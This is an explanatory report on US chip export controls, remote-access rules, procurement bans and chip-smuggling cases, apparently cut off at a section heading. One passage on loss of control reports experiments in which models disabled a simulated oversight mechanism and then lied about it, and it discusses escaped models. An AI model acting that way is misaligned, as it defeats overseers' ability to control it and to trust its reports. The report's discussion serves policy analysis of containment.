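# Export controls, procurement bans and chip tracking as instruments against dangerous AI

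## What are these instruments, and whom does each one guard against?

Export controls, procurement bans and chip tracking are among the main legal tools governments use to try to keep dangerous artificial intelligence from those who might misuse it. An export control forbids sending goods, software or technology abroad, or passing them to a foreign person, without a government licence. A procurement ban stops public bodies, and sometimes their contractors, from buying or using a particular system. Chip tracking means checking that an exported chip is where its owner says it is. Most of the law in this field is American, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules.

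### Chips, weights and copies

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly each unit in a network of simple calculating units affects the next. During training, a computer processes enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights whenever the model's output misses its target. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to guide, puts the heaviest stage of this work at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resources used are usually called compute, which means mainly the chips, but also the software and data centres that keep them running.

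Inference, which is running the finished model to answer a user's request, needs far less hardware than training. A model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on only a few, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. A government trying to prevent training can therefore watch a modest number of very large data centres, but preventing the use of an existing model means watching small clusters too. A few chips can run only about one copy of the model, though, and newer "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, use more compute for each task.

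The weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. Barnett puts the size at about one terabyte for the leading open-weight models, those whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. A file that size fits on a single portable drive. Publication can't be undone, because people who have downloaded the file keep their copies even if the hosting site removes its own. Barnett also argues that even if a state honestly deleted every copy of a dangerous secret model, it might have no way of proving this to its rivals.

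Chips are much easier to regulate. A shipment of them has to cross a border, and a chip can be in only one place at a time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that AI chips are highly specialised, come from a concentrated supply chain, and can be withheld by governments. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The specialised memory and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits also come from a handful of suppliers. Ownership is less concentrated, but the research group Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the AI compute in its data at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The data do not cover every owner.

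Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI chips with uranium, whose scarcity made it possible to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The comparison fits chips fairly well but model weights badly, because weights, unlike uranium, can be copied. It also fits new chips better than old ones. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a supply chain in which a few large distributors sell to a diffuse, worldwide network of small resellers. Barnett therefore expects that governments would find it considerably easier to track new chips than to find those already sold.

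### The instruments

Export controls on chips require sellers to get a licence before shipping the fastest AI chips to certain countries or customers. Measures of chip performance determine which products are covered. The current American controls began with restrictions on sales to China in October 2022 and October 2023. They also cover chipmaking equipment, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, because a country that could make its own chips would not need to import them.

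Export controls on models apply the same licensing approach to weights. They cover transferring the file to another country or to a foreign person, including through a download that never passes through customs. A customer abroad who sends questions to a model on an American server uses it remotely without receiving the weights, and whether a given control covers that customer is a separate legal question.

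In a procurement ban, a government forbids its own agencies to buy or use a system, and may forbid its contractors to do so too. The ban does not by itself make the system illegal, so private customers can keep using it.

The checks on exported chips exist mostly to make the chip controls work. Avellar and Grunewald sort them by whether they establish where a chip is, who is using it, or what it is being used for. To check location, an inspector can visit the data centre and compare serial numbers. A trusted server at a known location can also send the chip a signal and time the authenticated reply, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. Know-your-customer checks come earlier, when a seller or a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing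 over the internet) finds out who a customer is and who owns it.

Such checks fill a gap in the export rules. The rules depend on someone being able to tell what happens to a chip after the sale, notice when it is moved on through a third country, and stop a barred customer from renting equivalent compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. American legislators have been trying to provide some of them through the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exported AI chips to carry or come with a means of detecting diversion. The bill was still being negotiated as part of the annual defence bill in November 2026, when Rehman (2026) criticised its text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

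### Four dangers

The wording of these measures shows fairly clearly that their drafters were guarding against certain countries or their governments. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says chip smuggling is a problem because it undermines controls meant to keep adversaries from developing advanced AI. The White House's AI Action Plan, in the passage that Transformer quotes, calls for location checks to ensure that chips "are not in countries of concern". The Chip Security Act refers to "destinations of concern".

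Hendrycks and colleagues divide the threats from AI to national security into rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems. Procurement law also guards against a threat not on their list, the untrustworthy supplier.

The threat from a rival state is that it will build its own powerful AI for military or economic advantage. Frontier AI requires a great many chips, and a state that cannot make enough of them has to get them from someone else. CSIS reports an allegation that the Chinese technology firm Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Even deception on this scale would have required a manufacturer to accept and fill orders, which regulators can forbid and investigators can trace.

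Criminals and terrorists want to use a model, for instance to attack computer systems or to help make a biological weapon, but they don't need to train one, so a chip shortage hurts them much less than it hurts a state. They need only an account with a provider, a stolen copy of the weights, or an open-weight model whose safeguards they can remove. Bengio and colleagues found that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from models that stay on their developer's servers, where the developer can monitor use and release fixes. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose two other measures alongside chip tracking: protecting the weights from theft, and having AI companies detect and refuse malicious requests, much as DNA synthesis firms screen orders for known pathogens.

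Procurement bans guard against a different sort of adversary, the supplier whose product the customer has chosen to use. An agency that relies on an outside company's model may send it sensitive material and act on its answers. A hostile supplier, or a government with power over the supplier, could read that material or tamper with the model so that it behaves in ways the agency does not know about. Denying the supplier chips would not address these risks, so the agency protects itself by refusing to buy from it.

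Each of these cases involves a person or organisation that has to buy, rent, steal or sell something to get what it wants. An AI system that acts against its developer's wishes may not involve any such person or organisation. Researchers call a system misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with the intentions of the people who built it or use it, and this can happen without anyone meaning harm. In one experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, even though that goal fitted its training perfectly. In a more worrying laboratory result, some models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

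The boundary is somewhat blurred. Someone could instruct a system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts the deliberate release of highly autonomous systems as a possible route to loss of control. A careless rival state could also lose control of a model it built with smuggled chips, in which case the chip controls would have been aimed at the right target. But the developer could equally be a licensed, law-abiding company in the country that wrote the rules. Loss of control may also involve no single misbehaving system. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates adversarial cases, in which an AI system works against human control, from accidental ones, such as many automated systems interacting too fast for anyone to intervene.

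The table below sets out what each instrument takes for granted. A chokepoint is the step at which the instrument can stop the adversary.

| Instrument | Adversary it assumes | Chokepoint | Who must obey for it to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | A rival state, and firms that buy for it | Sale and shipment of advanced chips | Chip designers, manufacturers, exporters and resellers |
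| Export controls on models | A rival state or a hostile user who wants a copy or access | Transfer of the weights, or access where the rule covers it | The developer and anyone else who holds the weights or offers access |
| Procurement ban | A supplier that spies on or manipulates its customer | The public contract | Officials who buy and use software, and sometimes contractors |
| Location checks | A smuggler, or an owner who moves chips on | The chip after export | The chip's owner or the data-centre operator, and the exporter |
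| Know-your-customer checks | A buyer or renter who hides behind another name | The sale or the cloud account | The seller or the cloud provider |

The last column matters most for what follows. A chip control makes a seller liable to punishment for shipping a chip, but does not physically stop the shipment. Avellar and Grunewald stress that their methods for checking compliance only detect violations, so somebody must still investigate and act against the offender. An instrument of this kind can be useful despite a fair amount of cheating, because making evasion slower and more expensive helps against an adversary with limited time and money. But it needs someone within reach of the law who would rather comply than face the penalty.

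### Loss of control and the escaped model

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Their glossary instead uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses nearly the same one. The first wording is more useful here because it includes cases where recovery is "extremely costly" but possible. Gruetzemacher bases a scheme of emergency response on that distinction, in which governments need a plan for regaining control in those cases, while only preparation beforehand could have helped if regaining control is impossible.

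The definition deliberately leaves out ordinary failures, such as a chatbot giving a bad answer. Among the severe scenarios that Bengio and colleagues examine, it also leaves out those in which people who have come to rely on machines gradually hand decisions over to them. Some experts consider the remaining scenarios implausible, while others take even human extinction seriously as an outcome. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, but found that those abilities were improving. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so it concerns models that are now a year old.

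From here on, "escaped model" means a model running on computers where its developer cannot stop it and nobody else controls it. The second condition excludes cases such as a stolen copy run by a thief or an open-weight model run by a hobbyist. The developer cannot stop these either, but their operators can switch them off, and a court can order the operators to do so. An escaped model needs chips, electricity and a network connection like any other model, but it may be running without anyone having applied for a licence or signed a contract on its behalf.

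Containment means stopping such a model from spreading and from acting, whether or not every copy is destroyed. Gruetzemacher uses the word in a similar way. A contained system may survive if it can no longer operate freely, and removing the threat for good is a later step. This standard is easier to meet than destroying every copy of a file that fits on one drive, and it is a fair way to judge the instruments. Could rules for the people who sell chips, hold weights, sign contracts and run data centres contain a capable model that none of them controls?

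## How do export controls on AI chips work?

American export controls place most of the burden on the exporter, which must determine before shipping a chip whether the shipment needs a licence. That depends on what the chip is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. If it does need one, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants or refuses the licence under a published policy. The government has rewritten these rules several times since 2022, sometimes to close a gap that buyers or chip designers had found, and sometimes because a new administration disagreed with the last one.

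### One sale, step by step

Suppose a server manufacturer in Taiwan has an order for 1,000 H100s, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The buyer is a company in Singapore whose parent company is headquartered in Beijing.

American law applies to this sale even though nothing in it leaves the United States. BIS's rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations, covers American goods wherever they are, and its "foreign direct product" rules extend it to some goods made abroad. Broadly, a foreign-made chip falls under the regulations if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories depend on American machines and design software, so the regulations cover a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan. BIS would struggle to prosecute a company in Taiwan or Singapore, but it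 can cut the company off from American technology, which most firms in this industry badly need.

The manufacturer then classifies the product using BIS's list of controlled items, each of which has a code. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. Whether a chip comes under 3A090 depends mostly on its speed, and the H100 is far above the limit.

The licence requirement also depends on the destination and the customer. A chip in this class needs a licence to go to Macau, some other places, and any country in BIS's Country Group D:5, which covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Singapore joined these destinations in November 2026. A company also counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the company itself is in Singapore. The imaginary order therefore needs a licence both because of its destination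 and because of who owns the customer.

Some licence requirements depend on what the exporter knows about how the chips will be used. The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer that awareness when a person deliberately avoids the facts. Declining to ask an evasive customer who will use the servers therefore does not protect a seller. But a seller who asks sensible questions and is told convincing lies may still lack knowledge in this sense. Other requirements depend only on the chip and its destination, so a licence is needed whatever the exporter knows, though a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation.

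Finally, BIS reviews the application with other departments, such as Defense and State. Under a "presumption of denial", officials reject the application unless the applicant shows an unusually good reason to approve it. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh the risks of each sale without presuming either outcome. A change of review policy can therefore open or close a market even when the list of controlled chips stays the same.

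### Total processing performance

BIS measures a chip's speed as total processing performance, or TPP. The October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023), made it the main test. The calculation starts from the multiply-accumulate operation, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. AI models consist largely of such steps. The formula is:

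TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The factor of two accounts for the multiplication and the addition in each step. Bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips usually work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying by the bit length stops a designer from changing a chip's score just by quoting its speed at a different precision. If the scores still differ between precisions, the highest one counts.

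Manufacturers generally advertise speeds that already count the multiplication and the addition separately, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. Nvidia's datasheet for the main server version of the H100 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. This is the rate with "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some calculations involving zeros, and it is double the ordinary rate. BIS counts the ordinary rate of 989.5 trillion, which multiplied by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. The TPP is the same with 8-bit numbers, because the H100 is twice as fast but the bit length is half.

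A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more falls into the most strictly controlled class. Nvidia's older A100 is just above this threshold, with a TPP of 4,992. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is also in this class if its "performance density", the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. Without this second test, a buyer could build a powerful system from many small, efficient chips that each stayed under 4,800.

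TPP measures only arithmetic performance. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, which helps considerably in running large models. Two chips with the same TPP can therefore differ widely in value to a customer who mainly wants inference.

### Why the rules kept changing

The first controls, in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if it both reached the equivalent of 4,800 TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market. Their slower connections made them legal to sell there, but they calculated at much the same speed as the restricted chips and were still very good for AI.

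In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added one for performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to companies outside China with Chinese parents, since a chip sold to a neighbouring country or a foreign subsidiary could easily reach the same users. A later BIS notice, *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, gives the purpose in its full title: "to Restrict the PRC's [People's Republic of China's] Access to Advanced Computing".

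The Biden administration went much further in its last days. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set up a worldwide licensing system and added a control on the weights of some advanced models. Close allies would have faced few limits. Most other countries, including ones that were not adversaries, would have had quotas. The basic allowance was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. According to BIS's guidance, chips approved under an ordinary licence would count against the host country's allowance, while a company with a special authorisation would get its own.

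In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and American partners and allies had protested before this decision, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The announcement left companies unsure whether the parts of the rule that restated earlier guidance still applied, and this uncertainty lasted until BIS formally repealed the rule in November 2026.

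The next change made sales to China easier. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government, and argued that this would support American jobs. BIS put the policy into law the following month with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced the presumption of denial for China and Macau with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips. The chips must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Exporters must show that American customers have enough supply and that the sale will not use up factory capacity needed for them. Buyers need adequate security procedures, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and shipments of a product to China may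 not exceed half of its American sales.

Several of these conditions protect American customers from shortages and have little to do with military risk. BIS also kept the chips on the control list, so an exporter still needs a licence for each H200 sale, and the government can tighten the policy again without defining a new class of chip.

BIS addressed ownership again in May 2026, with guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms. If export controls depended only on the delivery address, a company in Beijing could buy chips through an office in another country. But the company could still rent chips from somebody else, even if the controls covered it and all its subsidiaries.

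### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For years, BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. It concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore lawfully buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese AI developer that could not have imported them. The chips stayed in Malaysia, and the developer received only the results of its calculations.

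*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrows this gap considerably. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to a company based in a D:5 country or Macau, or to one whose ultimate parent is based there. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

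"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the TPP of all the relevant chips added together. Divided by 15,832, this comes to about 758 H100s, so the imaginary order for 1,000 would be over the limit if a Chinese company used them all. With faster chips, the operator reaches it sooner:

| Nvidia chip | Ordinary 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Chips that reach 12,000,000 TPP |
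|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | about 760 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 330 |

Training a leading model takes far more chips than running a finished one, so this limit, though low for training, is generous for running one. BIS says it wants to prevent both uses, but the limit is much better suited to preventing training.

An operator cannot avoid the limit just by spreading chips over several buildings, because the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Five hundred H100s in Singapore and another five hundred in a linked centre in Malaysia would count as 1,000. Chips in unconnected centres belonging to different operators appear not to count together. Scattering chips this way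 would be awkward for a customer training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training, but much less of a problem for a customer running many separate copies of a model. Morrison Foerster advise the industry to consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up computing power, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

The rule also applies after the original sale. If a data centre buys its chips for permitted customers and later starts providing significant computing power to Chinese ones, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer must obtain a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase. A seller cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into foreign equipment. Export law normally has a *de minimis* exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content, but BIS has removed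 it for these sales.

Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". A data centre that already has all the chips it needs could ignore this threat for a while, but AI hardware ages quickly and few operators would want to lose access to the next generation. Morrison Foerster note that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may well dispute those assertions.

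The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS says these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". Large Chinese internet companies use a lot of computing power for them, so without the exception the rule would have disrupted much ordinary business. But the same chips can run a recommender system and train a language model later the same day, so a data-centre operator relying on the exception has to know what its customer is using them for.

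The rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The reports are due monthly (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia with relatively little delay, while chips for a Malaysian competitor need a licence. BIS also warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the consequences could include import restrictions and tougher licensing.

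The third part targets chips that Chinese companies design themselves and have made abroad. Factories must presume that an advanced chip belongs to the most strictly controlled class and is meant for data centres, unless they can rebut the presumption in certain permitted ways. BIS has now ruled out some of those ways for designers in countries subject to a licence requirement. This helps against front companies, because a factory can less easily rely on what a designer says a chip is for.

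BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, although BIS normally writes its own regulations. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This does not affect the rule's legal force, but BIS will have to interpret and enforce a text that others drafted.

In the rule's opening summary, BIS says the rule will prevent "certain foreign actors from leveraging advanced computing power" to threaten American security and foreign policy. It later refers to models "capable of supporting military- and intelligence-related activities", and mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. (The text uses "super intelligence" throughout only because an executive order has substituted that term for "artificial intelligence".)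 These are all things that a hostile government or company might do with a model. BIS does not include a model acting against its own developer among its reasons.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule regulates rented computing power indirectly, by attaching a condition to the delivery or later use of a physical chip. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access directly by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind these controls. As CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains, BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports, and the bill would let it require licences for remote access and impose penalties. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026.

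The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a bill printed in full in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as access by a foreign person, through a network connection, to an item that is physically somewhere else. The access must be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent", so a customer could break the rules through carelessness, although the bill does not change the standard of proof for criminal cases. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

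Supporters in the House mainly argued that the rules should treat renting chips like buying them. "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either," said Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan. Michael Lawler, the bill's sponsor, called remote access a "major loophole" that allowed the Chinese Communist Party to use American technology through the cloud. Gabe Amo, a Democrat from Rhode Island, also supported the bill, but blamed the Trump administration for part of the problem. He said the AI Diffusion Rule had included steps against remote access by adversaries, and that the administration had dropped the rule without replacing it.

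One speaker, Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington, came close to discussing loss of control. He did not want countries of concern, which he named as Russia, Iran, North Korea and China (including Hong Kong and Macau), to use American chips to train "systems that evade human oversight". The danger was still a system that a foreign adversary had trained, and the proposed answer was to deny the adversary the chips. Nobody in the debate discussed an American company losing control of a model in its own data centre.

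BIS's November rule weakened the case for the bill, but it seems to leave a gap that the bill would fill. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, argued in June that the statute should cover cloud services so that adversaries could not reach chips they were barred from acquiring physically. The November rule works through exports and transfers abroad, and BIS describes it as applying to overseas data centres. Chips bought and installed in the United States therefore seem to be outside it, even if a Chinese company in Beijing rents them remotely. The bill's definition would cover them. It would also go beyond chips, since Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* describes its subject as remote access to American "goods, software, or technology", a phrase that could matter for AI models too.

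A statute would also give the policy a firmer basis. Wiley notes that the new rule does not entirely overturn BIS's old position on cloud computing, and a company challenging the rule could point to that history. But the bill would not by itself stop anyone from renting a chip, because an administration that saw no serious risk, or that cared more about cloud companies' sales, could decline to make the necessary determination.

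The Senate had a companion bill by June. In early December 2026 the House's version of the annual defence bill contained three other measures on chips: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to adversary countries, much as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act is about detecting diverted chips, and the Match Act deals with chipmaking equipment. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, does not list the Remote Access Security Act among them. Bloomberg reported on 8 December that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days, with support from both parties.

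## Have the chip controls kept computing power from their targets?

The chip controls have left China with far less computing power than the United States, but they have not kept advanced American chips out of the country, and the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. BIS designed the controls mainly to deny Chinese companies and the Chinese state the means to build the most capable systems. By that standard the record is mixed, and the evidence about how many chips reached China despite the controls is poor.

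### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody keeps a count of smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that journalists and prosecutors happen to have found. The most quoted estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Washington think tank CNAS. Its median estimate for 2024 is about 140,000 chips, in a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

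Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling, including one $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, although Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity to produce a range of results. They modelled two ways chips might reach China. Shell companies might buy modest numbers from resellers in third countries and send them on, or smugglers might set up real cloud companies outside China, buy in bulk and re-export part of the stock. The median estimate was that smuggled chips made up 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range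 of 1 to 40 per cent.

The trade seems to have grown quickly. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would reach China that year.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the estimate through 2025 and counts in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same arithmetic speed. Its median estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI reached this figure using two methods. On the export side, its researchers added up the chips in indictments and news reports, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the likely number of dealers by each dealer's likely sales, which gave a median of about 700,000.

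That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the export-side figure depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI puts that share at about a quarter, but possibly as low as a tenth or as high as four fifths. It based the middle value partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The dealer-side figure was produced with much of the same method that Grunewald and Fist used, so it isn't an independent check on their work.

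According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Customs figures sometimes differ for innocent reasons, such as how each country records goods that pass through a third port, but large-scale smuggling through Malaysia would produce a gap like this one of more than $3 billion.

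Small quantities can matter too. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. That is too few to train a leading model, but most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, and one purpose of the controls is to keep chips from military research.

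The Super Micro case (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and the Megaspeed case (about 111,000) account for nearly 90% of the chips on Epoch AI's list of allegations. Courts have not tested most of the claims in either case.

### Super Micro

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian company that builds AI servers. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The prosecutors did not charge the company, whose chief executive says the men deceived it.

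The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang got executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls "Company-1", to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to Company-1 through its facilities in Taiwan. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025, and that most of the rest ended up there too. Because the exact share is uncertain, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth went to China.

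As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to have the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

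For the inspections, prosecutors say, the conspirators filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of machines already in China. They used the dummies for a company audit in August 2025 and a Commerce Department officer's inspection in December. Before the officer's visit, surveillance cameras allegedly filmed Sun and another broker loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the dummies and their boxes.

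Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is strong evidence that a smuggling scheme existed, but it does not establish how large the scheme was or what the other two men did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

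If the account is right, the exporter did most of what the law expects, including asking questions, stopping shipments and sending auditors. These precautions work only if the exporter's senior staff want to know what they reveal. The inspections also came late, since an inspector who finds a dummy server in December is discovering that the real one left months earlier.

### Megaspeed

Much less is settled about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business and appears to be unconnected with Company-1. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and that Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI included Megaspeed on its list because of this difference of about 50,000 chips. The uncatalogued chips could be in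 storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

Megaspeed denies any smuggling. It says that inspections by BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia found no violations, and Nvidia has said that the claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). But Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after American investigators asked for records of its sales to the company.

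Those dates come from a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice Departments, summarised in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, and Justice now leads a criminal one. The departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but did not say that any had. Singapore police investigated whether servers exported to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere. They concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence of an offence by Megaspeed's then chief executive, although they believed she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role. They gave her a warning and barred her from returning to the country.

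BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips but, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, did not say that any diversion had taken place. Any application to supply them now faces a presumption of denial.

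The listing came 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) describes heavy pressure from Congress, which grew when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The Treasury Secretary publicly blamed the delay on the Commerce Secretary, whom President Trump defended as being careful not to upset China. Even after the listing, a former National Security Council official questioned whether BIS had drafted it to cover chips made abroad. BIS insists that it does.

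Diplomacy probably explains some of the delay, and a shortage of staff may have contributed. Grunewald and Fist counted six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Prosecutors have been more active lately. The joint statement on Megaspeed lists 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration.

### Renting, subsidiaries and home-made chips

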